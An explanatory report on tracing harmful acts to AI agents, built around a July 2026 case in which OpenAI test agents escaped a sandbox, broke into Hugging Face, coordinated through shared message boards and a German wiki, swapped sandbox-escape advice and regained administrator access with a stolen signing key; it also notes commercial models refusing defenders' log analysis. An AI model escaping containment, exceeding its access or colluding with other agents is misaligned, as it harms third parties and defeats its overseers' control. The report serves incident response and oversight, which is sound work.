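# Tracing a harm to an AI model while the incident is under way

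## What investigators need to know, and who holds the evidence

In computer security, attribution means linking a harmful act to its source. Historically, that source has been a person, a criminal group or a state. Now it can also be an AI agent, which is a language model (like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to act over many steps. An agent can break into a network, run a telephone scam or overload a website with requests, either because its operator wants it to or because something has gone wrong.

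A government that hears of such an event while it is under way needs to find out quickly whether an AI system is involved, if so which model it is and whose, and whether the threat is still going on. This triage comes long before a trial or a public accusation.

If no AI system is involved, police and network defenders can treat the event as an ordinary crime and don't need to spend the first day calling AI companies. But it is hard to establish whether AI was involved. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) points out that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods. Its cautionary example is the 2016 crash of Australia's first online census, which didn't involve AI. Officials and the public suspected a foreign state, and it took months to establish that an amateur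 attack had brought down a poorly built system.

Knowing the model and the company behind it makes quicker remedies possible. Many agents reach their model through a vendor, a company that runs the model on its own servers and records each call against an account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the vendor can warn the account's holder, slow the account down, suspend it or close it. If the agent comes from a developer's own testing, as in the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face, the developer can stop the run. A government can warn other targets even if it knows only the name of a tool. According to an Odia-language report by ETV Bharat (2026), the FBI issued such a warning on 13 November 2026 about ARTEX, an automated attack framework that criminals had used since at least August.

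Investigators also need to know whether the threat persists, because a victim who shuts an agent out has removed it from only one network. Suspending an account may not end the threat either. In one scenario from NIST, the US standards institute, a state runs an attack through several accounts at one AI provider. Investigators can't wait for a full explanation of the incident before addressing this. In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor for the US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and calls for every system to have a containment plan for that period. Microsoft also advises responders to contain an incident before investigating it.

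### Seven levels of attribution

"Which AI was it?" can mean several things. From the general to the particular, an investigator may try to establish:

1. AI or human: whether an agent, a person or some mixture of the two carried out the actions.
2. Model family: the line of models, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek.
3. Exact version: the particular release, since abilities and safeguards change from one to the next.
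4. Harness: the software around the model that gives it tools, passes it results and controls its steps.
5. Vendor: the company whose servers ran the model, which need not be the company that developed it.
6. Account: the customer against whom the vendor recorded the calls.
7. Responsible person: whoever set the agent going, or has to answer for it.

An invented case shows how little answering one question may help investigators answer the next. Something logs in to a county pension fund with a clerk's stolen password and starts changing the bank details of retired teachers. It sends several requests a second for six hours, and after each failed attempt it tries a sensible variation almost at once. The fund's technicians reasonably conclude that an AI agent is at work, but they don't know which one. The payment system requires a written reason for every change, so a specialist compares those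 reasons with samples from known models. They resemble the writing of one model family, Heron. Heron has four releases in service, and the specialist can't tell the latest two apart by their prose. The software also drops any request that takes longer than two minutes, as one free harness does, but thousands of people have downloaded that harness, so identifying it doesn't point to any particular person.

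Heron's developer and two cloud companies sell access to the model, so there are three possible vendors. One of the cloud companies eventually finds the calls in its records, under the account of a dental practice. The dentist has never heard of the pension fund. Someone stole the practice's access key in the spring, and detectives may need a year to find the thief. Suspending the dentist's account would still have stopped the changes on Friday night, at least until the thief used another stolen key.

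The dentist example is realistic, and the account holder in such cases is another victim. ETV Bharat reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, dealt with many cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into cloud accounts and used up the owners' AI allowance. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who entered a victim's cloud environment through an exposed access token and then switched on AI services there.

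Investigators can also skip levels or be left with gaps between them. After an attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, the Israeli security firm Dream knew that the harnesses were Hermes and OpenClaw because it had found an archive of nearly 1,400 files from the operation, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) notes that Dream could not determine the model. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that the attackers came from overseas and had combined AI agents with conventional hacking. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (Liu) reports that neither the ministry nor Dream would confirm who the attackers were. Investigators therefore had a mixed answer at the first level, a firm answer at the fourth, and no answer at most of the others.

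Researchers who catalogue incidents afterwards find the same gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, covers three parties: the one that used the system, the one that put it on the market under its own name, and the supplier of the component that failed. It codes each party separately as named, described without a name, or unknown.

### The victim's half and the vendor's half

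The later levels are hard because the evidence for them sits in two places. The victim sees what the agent did: the actions, the network addresses they came from, and the passwords and accounts it used. None of this identifies the vendor, let alone the customer. The vendor holds the session log, its record of the inputs, outputs, times and account for one run of a model. But it sees only what passes between the agent and the model, not the commands taking effect on somebody else's computer. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. A vendor cannot efficiently use a victim's complaint to pick out one session among the many it is serving at the same moment. They propose that an investigator plant a canary, distinctive content placed where the agent will read it, so that the vendor has something to search for.

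The operator, who built the agent and runs it, holds both halves of the evidence. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells organisations whose own AI systems have misbehaved to work out from their logs which users and sessions were involved, what prompts they used, which tools the system called and what happened as a result. An honest operator can do this, but a criminal one has good reason not to.

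A government usually starts with neither half of the evidence. It relies on what victims report and what vendors disclose, and the channels for both are limited. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. Sharing threat and incident information across those groups ranked second in importance.

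All this assumes a hosted model, which users can reach only through a vendor's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it themselves. If an attacker runs one on private machines, there is no vendor, account or session log, and the developer has no record of the use. Investigators have only what the victim saw and whatever they can find on the attacker's computers.

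Where the model ran matters more, though, than whether its weights are public. Attackers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company leave a record there like any other customer, and Chocron and colleagues include such cases among those their protocol can handle. In other cases a record exists, but nobody outside the company can obtain it. Lee argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop because the companies behind those models do not report criminal misuse. A single attack can also use both vendor-hosted and locally hosted models, so a vendor's log might cover only part of it. The attack system that Google described in November 2026 combined frontier models with locally hosted ones, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

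### Evidence of a model and evidence of an account

Behaviour means which steps an agent takes, in what order and how fast, and how it recovers from errors. It can suggest that an agent is present and help identify the model or harness. Text is whatever the agent writes along the way, from phishing messages to code comments. Models differ in wording and organisation, much as people do.

A fingerprint is a pattern that arises unintentionally and helps to identify a model. A watermark is a signal that someone deliberately places in a model's output so that a detector can recognise it later. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and adds that a watermark has to be in place before the harm, whereas investigators can look for a fingerprint afterwards, although their conclusion will be only probable. Both ordinarily lead to a model or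 its maker, but don't show which of the model's many users was responsible.

Credentials and network traces (stolen passwords, access keys, the addresses from which traffic came) lead to machines and accounts, but investigators need to treat them with care because the owner may be innocent. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, imagines an attack on a US defence computer that appears to come from an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas but is the work of a man in Greece who has taken over her machine. Only the session log ties a particular run of a model to a particular account, so it matters a great deal in the first hours. Even a good fingerprint cannot replace it, because a fingerprint can at best narrow the list of vendors to ask.

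### How this differs from asking who did it

Before AI models were involved, cyber attribution already had a settled question, which *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) puts as "who did it?" It describes investigators working upwards from how an intrusion happened, to what kind of operation it was, to who ordered it and why, with uncertainty tending to grow along the way. Investigators piece together several kinds of evidence, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* lists the attacker's techniques, the malware, the servers behind it and the likely motive. Lin separates three possible answers: a machine, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. He holds that the right one to seek depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. This applies to AI incidents too, because a state needs to identify a person or a government to punish or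 deter, but may need to identify only an account to stop an agent while the incident is under way.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify the model and harness carrying out an attack, rather than the person behind it. Its method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, using traces that agents left on decoy services. This gives a defender a good deal of information about the attacking software but none about its owner.

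The other change is that with agents, investigators cannot wait to establish intent before they start attribution. Traditional attribution, as Lin describes it, mostly begins once investigators have decided that an incident was foul play. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. Its operator meant no harm, probably does not know about the problem, and would switch the agent off if somebody could find out whom to call.

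Investigators can miss AI involvement or see it where there is none, and both mistakes are easier to make than headline accuracy figures suggest. A test for AI involvement has a true-positive rate, the share of real cases it catches, and a false-positive rate, the share of other cases it wrongly flags. Suppose a hypothetical test has rates of 90% and 5%, and AI agents carried out 20 of 1,000 intrusions. The test would catch 18 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the other 980, so only about one in four flags would be correct.

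A false accusation can cut off an innocent customer or halt a developer's legitimate work while the real agent carries on. Mistaken attribution can also lead operators to retrain a model when the fault lies in an agent's corrupted memory, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns. The stakes are higher when the accused is a foreign state, because poor attribution undermines a government's credibility and eventually its security, as Rid and Buchanan argue. AI may make such errors more likely. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders of the firm RunSafe Security expects more attackers to imitate the style, language and infrastructure of others, which used to take considerable skill.

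When investigators fail to trace an incident to an AI agent, the agent keeps running and other targets go unwarned. Egan and Nie argue that, without a way to recognise AI-enabled incidents, a government also lacks the evidence to adapt its defences.

How much proof investigators need therefore depends on the step they plan to take next. A mistaken suspension does little damage if the vendor can lift it in the morning, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises making containment reversible for this kind of situation. A public accusation against another state, however, is very hard to take back. Waiting for certainty also risks losing the session log that would settle the question, because the vendor keeps it only for a limited time in the model that Chocron and colleagues use.

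## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: matching the attack to OpenAI and stopping it

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies store and share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into its production systems, the computers that serve its users. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and nobody there had told them to attack another company. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and it had reduced their safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. They got out and searched for the test's solutions on Hugging Face.

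Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated their own side of the intrusion without knowing that the other was investigating. Hugging Face had detailed evidence of an intruder but didn't know whose it was. OpenAI had the records that would identify the intruder, but nobody there was searching them for signs of an attack on another company.

### Eleven days from the first action to a name

The dates below come from Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), and from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Times are in UTC.

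| Date | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 02:28: first action that Hugging Face later recovered, on an outside machine | The test is running |
| 11 July | Agents enter the production systems | The test is running |
| 13 July | 14:14: last recovered action; Hugging Face cuts off access | Agents turn to OpenAI's own network |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion, model unknown | Agents are still active |
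| 17 July | Receives OpenAI's enquiry | Asks, as a customer, whether the intruder reached its data |
| 19 July | | 12:03: a monitoring tool raises an alert; 17:37: responders begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and makes the link |
| 21 July | | Discloses its role publicly |

The alert came ten days and nine and a half hours after the first recovered action, and nearly six days after the last one. The link to OpenAI came on 20 July, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, seven days after Hugging Face shut them out, and four days after it announced that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI told the public the next day.

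Hugging Face's staff expelled the agents without knowing where they came from, so attribution played no part in ending the attack there. It did matter at OpenAI, where the agents were still running, but five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the test. In that time, agents took full control of an underlying machine, read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account.

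Reuters had described much of the delay, citing unnamed sources, a month before OpenAI's report appeared. Its article, published in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, differs from OpenAI's account in two places, one of which is the date of first contact. Reuters says the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July, while OpenAI dates its first contact to 17 July. Both can be right if Reuters' sources didn't count a routine customer enquiry as communication about the hack.

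The other difference, over what led to OpenAI's discovery, is harder to resolve. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI staff spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face's announcement, but Reuters could not establish what had prompted them to look. According to OpenAI's report, the discovery came from an automated alert on the Sunday, which had no known connection to Hugging Face at the time. OpenAI's monitoring may eventually have worked by itself, or the discovery may have depended on the victim's announcement. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its article contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when asked to describe them.

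OpenAI's version has a timestamp, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the report's key findings, but it is still the company's account of its own failure. The two versions agree on the main point, that OpenAI recognised the agents as its own only after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and told the public.

### What Hugging Face could and could not tell

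Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because a language model was helping to sort its security alerts, and several signals that might have been dismissed as noise fit together. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes thousands of actions spread across many short-lived computing environments. The company concluded from these that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign, and it thought the harness looked like one built for security research. Both conclusions held up reasonably well.

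Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. It considered two possibilities, a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and an open-weight model without any. The difference mattered to investigators because only a hosted model would have had a vendor they could contact. In fact, the agents came from a developer's own laboratory, and the developer itself had turned down their safeguards. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could report only that an AI agent framework was responsible.

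Hugging Face's analysts first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Hugging Face could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

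The Record asked whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not turned to an open-weight model. The question is reasonable, because Hugging Face used the model partly to work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and a list of credentials later connected the two investigations. Hugging Face might have compiled the list by hand, but probably not as soon. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders freer use of its models for security work, but this helps only one company, and it came after the attack. Other potential victims would do well to follow Hugging Face's advice and have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

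The disclosure of 16 July mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. The later timeline gives about 17,600 actions, which Hugging Face grouped into some 6,280 clusters. It drew these actions from its own logs and from some of the logs that the agents had left on their launchpad, an outside machine they had taken over. Hugging Face retrieved the launchpad logs while expelling the agents, then matched them with its own.

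The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* give an idea of how much evidence the launchpad added: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. The first two days, before the agents entered the production systems, account for 28% of the total, and Hugging Face could have seen little of that activity from inside its own network. Investigators can therefore add considerably to the victim's side of the evidence if they reach the intermediate machines while the logs still exist.

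Hugging Face and OpenAI give different times for when the agents first had full control of the launchpad. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that, in Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agents ran their first command with full control at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's event table lists the first confirmed control of that kind at 11:34. The companies may have meant slightly different things, or one of them may lack some of the records. The gap of about seven and a half hours doesn't matter for most purposes, but it would if an investigator were trying to establish which of two agents had gained control first.

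The launchpad ran on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. One of Modal's customers had left an application open to the internet, and the agents took over that customer's environment without getting into Modal's platform. Early descriptions suggested that the agents had broken into Modal itself, and according to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face amended its post to make clear that they had not. Hatagale notes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the test, ExploitGym, is an academic benchmark and not OpenAI's own. Hugging Face also corrected its timeline, which now specifies that ExploitGym's maintainers had nothing to do with how OpenAI ran it.

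Dubach records a third change, to the length of the incident. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. Anyone deciding how far back to search for damage needs to know which figure they have. Outsiders had neither figure for some time. According to Fortune (2026), neither company had given the exact date of the attack as of 24 July, so another organisation that suspected the same agents would not have known which days of its own logs to check.

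### How the two investigations met

OpenAI's responders found the link while dealing with what they thought was an internal problem. The alert of 19 July concerned unusual requests involving Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran on its own servers so that isolated agents could install what they needed. The responders then traced the agents to an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. The agents had used this staging account to keep stolen data and tools between steps.

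The responders removed the account's files from public view and preserved them. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among them and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because the intruder in its systems had taken them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, identifies this reply as the moment OpenAI realised what had happened. Hugging Face then mentioned that its investigation had also found OpenAI's Artifactory server name and the same staging account.

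All three matches are a different kind of evidence from a guess based on behaviour, since another model might behave the same way. Access credentials are normally long random strings, so two investigations don't find the same one by coincidence. The two replaced credentials therefore showed that both companies were looking at the same stolen credentials.

They did not by themselves show who had stolen it. OpenAI's agents had collected 14 Hugging Face user credentials from a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. A match on one of those would be much weaker evidence than a match on a secret from inside Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI's report does not specify which kind the two were. OpenAI concluded only that the match made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident.

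The server name is the only one of the three that points to an owner, because a company's server has one operator, who can read its logs, while a model has many users. But an intruder who wanted OpenAI to take the blame could have planted the name. The name was also useless until somebody recognised it. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it didn't know which model was responsible, so it had either not yet found the name or not realised what it implied.

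The agents used the staging account from 9 to 13 July, the exact dates of the campaign, which links the two sets of events in time. But the account is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence for the attacker's identity. It belonged to an unconnected user whose password had leaked into a public archive, where a second intruder could also have found it. Naming the account's holder as the attacker would have repeated the mistake of blaming the dentist.

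The matches are also not fully independent, because the credentials came from the staging account, and some of that account's contents were public. A stranger who found those files could in principle have had both the account and the credentials. The server name makes that explanation less likely, and OpenAI's records of its agents working inside Hugging Face rule it out.

A fingerprint would probably have done worse here. Pasquini and colleagues' method in *Say Shibboleth* chooses among models that researchers have already sampled, but the model behind most of this attack had never been available outside OpenAI, so no outsider had samples to compare it with. Some of the agents did run on a model that was already on sale, but correctly identifying that model would have led investigators to search among OpenAI's customers. Still, with even a rough guess at the model family, Hugging Face would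 have known on 16 July which company to call first.

The companies were in contact the next day but didn't find the connection. OpenAI asked, as a customer would, whether the intruder had reached its data. Hugging Face's public disclosure listed no server names or accounts that another company could have looked up in its own logs. If Hugging Face had privately given such a list to the main AI developers, perhaps through the law enforcement agencies it had already informed, the attack might have been matched to OpenAI up to three days sooner. The time saved depends on when Hugging Face found the server name and the staging account, and neither company has given those dates.

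### Separating the two models

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to "a combination of OpenAI models": GPT‑5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a more capable model that it had not released. A week later, it said the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The report of 26 August, five weeks after the first disclosure, was the first to describe what each model had done.

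Agents running on the prototype, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, found the way out of the sandbox, carried out the main break-in at Hugging Face, and took control of the launchpad. The agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol did less. One used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. Another got code running on a production machine by repeating a break-in method that had already worked, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. A third copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one, and a fourth read ten protected rows of another dataset.

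Hugging Face could hardly have told the two models apart by itself. Agents on both models used Artifactory as an improvised message board, where they shared stolen credentials and methods. From outside, two models using the same stolen key in the same way look like one intruder. OpenAI could distinguish them because it had the records of the individual test runs and presumably knew which model had powered each. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, also reviewed the agents' behaviour.

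Each model's role in the attack affects what a government should ask for. On 21 July, an official who knew only that GPT‑5.6 Sol had taken part might reasonably have considered pressing OpenAI to withdraw it from sale. It later became clear that a prototype was mainly responsible, that OpenAI could block access to the prototype without affecting any customer, and that GPT‑5.6 Sol had been running without its commercial safeguards. OpenAI says that in its later tests, the usual harness and instructions greatly reduced this kind of behaviour. OpenAI ran those tests itself and calls some of them preliminary.

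### The warnings that OpenAI did not connect

OpenAI's staff had seen much of this behaviour before July. On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had a file it lacked, and others soon began to read and answer such notes. In late May an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network. The responders traced this to ExploitGym and discovered the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory and took it out of service. Responders investigating on 5 July found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, removed the shared credential and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

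Different people at OpenAI knew at different times that the agents were communicating, that they had reached the internet, and that they had broken into a server. The company concedes that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or what it meant. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. The on-call decision of 27 June seems the most serious failure, because the responders had by then correctly traced the odd activity to a test and seem to have been reassured by that.

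Another warning was visible outside the company. Reuters reported in September (*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, The Straits Times) that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, had found traces of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face from as early as 13 May. The agents had taken over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for a way in. He and others who examined the evidence found no sign that they succeeded.

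Two outside experts agreed that the activity fitted OpenAI's agents, and one said it matched their known behaviour "to a tee". Attribution based on behaviour has weaknesses, but OpenAI didn't dispute this one. It replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately notified Hugging Face of what Wiedermann-Moeller found. Researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond the single stolen credential described in OpenAI's report.

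OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and it did not cover the July tests. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had tuned the monitor to catch this sort of behaviour after studying the incident, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch new kinds of behaviour.

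The change in procedure may matter more. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, staff who were still unsure about the alert on 27 June would have had to pause the activity, provided that somebody had rated the alert as severe.

### Was it over?

By 16 July Hugging Face had closed the route that the agents used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials it knew they had taken. It had to be thorough because the agents had rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. But Hugging Face could check only its own systems. The agents were still running at OpenAI, where they worked their way to full administrator control of a research cluster between 13 and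 19 July. Anyone watching from Hugging Face would have seen six quiet days and might have concluded that the threat had passed.

On 19 July, agents running on another internal prototype, in a separate test, found material that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory. It included a stolen key for signing access passes and code for forging them. The agents used these to make themselves administrators again, though nobody had passed them any instructions. Shutting down Internal Model 1 on 13 July would not have prevented this, because the key and code were in shared storage, where any capable agent could find them.

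In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six computing environments that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that served as the message board, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made for themselves. Later that day the company blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research environment's outside connections. It first blocked the agents' access to Artifactory, then removed Artifactory from the research environment.

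Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's family and locked the weights, or trained parameters. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a copy of a model saved at some stage of its training) from the same family. This checkpoint had seen little use, which is probably why the first search missed it. The 23 July report had therefore been wrong for six days, though no harm seems to have resulted.

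The table is a checklist, drawn from this record, for deciding whether such a threat has ended. For most items, OpenAI or Hugging Face at some point appeared to have met the condition but had not.

| Before declaring the threat over | What happened in July 2026 | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The victim has closed the way in and rebuilt the machines that the agents reached | Hugging Face had done this by 16 July, while the agents were still running elsewhere | The victim |
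| The operator has stopped every run and blocked new ones | OpenAI began stopping runs on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the end of 20 July | The operator |
| The developer has searched for every copy of the model, including derived and little-used ones | A further checkpoint turned up six days after the first all-clear | The developer |
| Everyone affected has revoked the credentials that the agents held and replaced any keys that can produce new ones | Another model regained administrator access with an old signing key | The victim, the operator and outside services |
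| Investigators have copied, then removed, whatever the agents left behind | Preserved files led OpenAI to Hugging Face; leftover files let other agents back in | The operator and whoever hosts the files |
| The owners of other machines and accounts that the agents used have checked them | The agents used a Modal customer's application and a stranger's storage account | Those owners, once somebody tells them |
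| Someone has watched the repaired system for long enough, with monitoring that could detect a recurrence | Agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the rebuilt Artifactory going online on 6 July | The operator, preferably with an outside check |

The case doesn't establish how long is long enough, but two days was too short, and six quiet days at the victim's end didn't show what was happening at the source. The kind of repair also matters, because cleaning a server doesn't help much if the model that returns to it has learned the same behavior. On 6 July, OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and cleared the message board. But Internal Model 1 had been in training while agents were using that first board, and on 8 July its agents found another way to build one.

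Without help, a victim can confirm only the first condition and part of the fourth. Confirming the rest requires the operator, the developer or strangers who may not know they are involved, so a government can't rely on the victim's all-clear to decide whether the threat persists. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on private machines, nobody will confirm the second and third conditions, and officials can truthfully announce only that the agents are out of a particular network.

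Some items on the list stayed unresolved for a long time, even with a cooperative developer. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI reported that it was still finding outside accounts that its agents had used. It had counted four accounts on four services in connection with Hugging Face, plus a few from other tests, and was notifying the services' owners. The traces from May that Wiedermann-Moeller found became known only in September.

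## A German wiki, a Canadian archive and Australia's Medicare portal: who noticed and who was told

Hugging Face's security staff noticed their intruder within days. Before that intrusion, in May and June 2026, AI agents turned up on websites whose owners were watching less closely. They filled a dormant German wiki with messages, tried to break into a search service at Library and Archives Canada, and got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents on the wiki and in the Medicare portal were its own. Nobody has established whose agents probed the Canadian archive, but Transluce, a San Francisco research lab that looks for traces of AI agents online, suspects they were OpenAI's.

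These agents were looking up facts, and some tried to force their way past a website that didn't supply the answer. None of them seems to have been taking a hacking test.

| | German wiki (DSEWiki) | Library and Archives Canada | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known activity | 24 May to 22 June, then 1–2 July | 28 May and 9 June | 19 June, Canberra time |
| First to notice | A moderator, on 2 June | Transluce, by 28 September | OpenAI, by 12 August |
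| Who made the attribution | Outside researchers, then OpenAI | Nobody with confidence | OpenAI |
| Main evidence | Account names, network addresses and timing, then OpenAI's confirmation | Behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents | OpenAI's records of its own runs |
| When the owner or government learned of it | 2 June for the edits; 4 September, at the latest, for the link to OpenAI | 28 September | 10 September |
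| Days from the first activity | 9 for the edits; 103 for the link to OpenAI | 123 | 83 |

### Reading the messages on the wiki

DSEWiki is a 25-year-old German-language site for software developers that people had edited about 20 times in the ten years before May 2026. According to Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May, and a moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. The moderator had little reason to think this was anything but spam. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. When the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies under names that came last in the alphabet. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final flurry at the start of July.

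Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, found the messages in August, after the Hugging Face attack prompted them to look for other agents on the open internet. They asked a language model what kinds of website an agent might be able to write to even if its developer had meant to give it read-only access, and old wikis were among the answers. Their report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, came out on 4 September, the same day as a Reuters article about it.

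The researchers who analysed the messages had strong evidence that AI agents had written them. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the writers used 3,700 different names in six weeks, on a site with few visitors. They exchanged answers to research questions and advice on getting round the limits of a sandbox, which would be of no use to a human spammer. Ars Technica thought the agents were probably taking a test of hacking ability, but the researchers concluded that the task was to look things up on the web within a time limit.

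The evidence for OpenAI's involvement in particular consisted of account names, network addresses and timing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that roughly half the accounts had names referring to the company, such as OpenAIResearcher. But a prankster or another company's agent could have chosen the same names.

The addresses are harder to fake but less specific. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* traces about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI is a major Azure customer, but so are many other companies. An investigator could therefore tell from the addresses which vendor to ask, and Microsoft could presumably have looked up the account.

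Timing seems to be the best of the three clues. The site publicly logs its visitors' addresses, and the researchers found visits that they linked to OpenAI. They report that the agents' activity collapsed a day after OpenAI's employees found out about it. A prankster could copy a name and rent Azure servers, but could not easily get OpenAI's staff to visit the site. Whoever ran the agents was also the most likely to have stopped them all at once.

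SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website* (2026) gives the opposite order, with OpenAI employees visiting only after the activity had stopped. If so, the visits would be evidence that OpenAI was interested in the wiki, but not that it had switched anything off. The researchers' order is probably more reliable because they worked from the site's own records, but they presented the whole reconstruction as a best guess. They could read what the agents had posted but not the reasoning that OpenAI's systems had recorded, and they didn't know whether the task was part of training or testing.

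OpenAI first told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not seen. On 5 September, the day after publication, it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it called the "wiki incident", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It didn't say when it had found out, but Reuters' unnamed sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. If the researchers have interpreted the visits correctly, somebody at the company knew by about 21 June, eleven weeks before the confirmation. The sources also said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

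Two members of Congress had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer. According to Nolan, the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when, so it is unclear whether the Commission knew before the public did.

Once the messages were public, other people could search for similar ones. Wiedermann-Moeller, who also found the May probing of Hugging Face, had his own AI agent search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. By 10 September he and other volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They had not linked the activity on most of the new sites to any company, and nobody had independently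 confirmed much of what they found.

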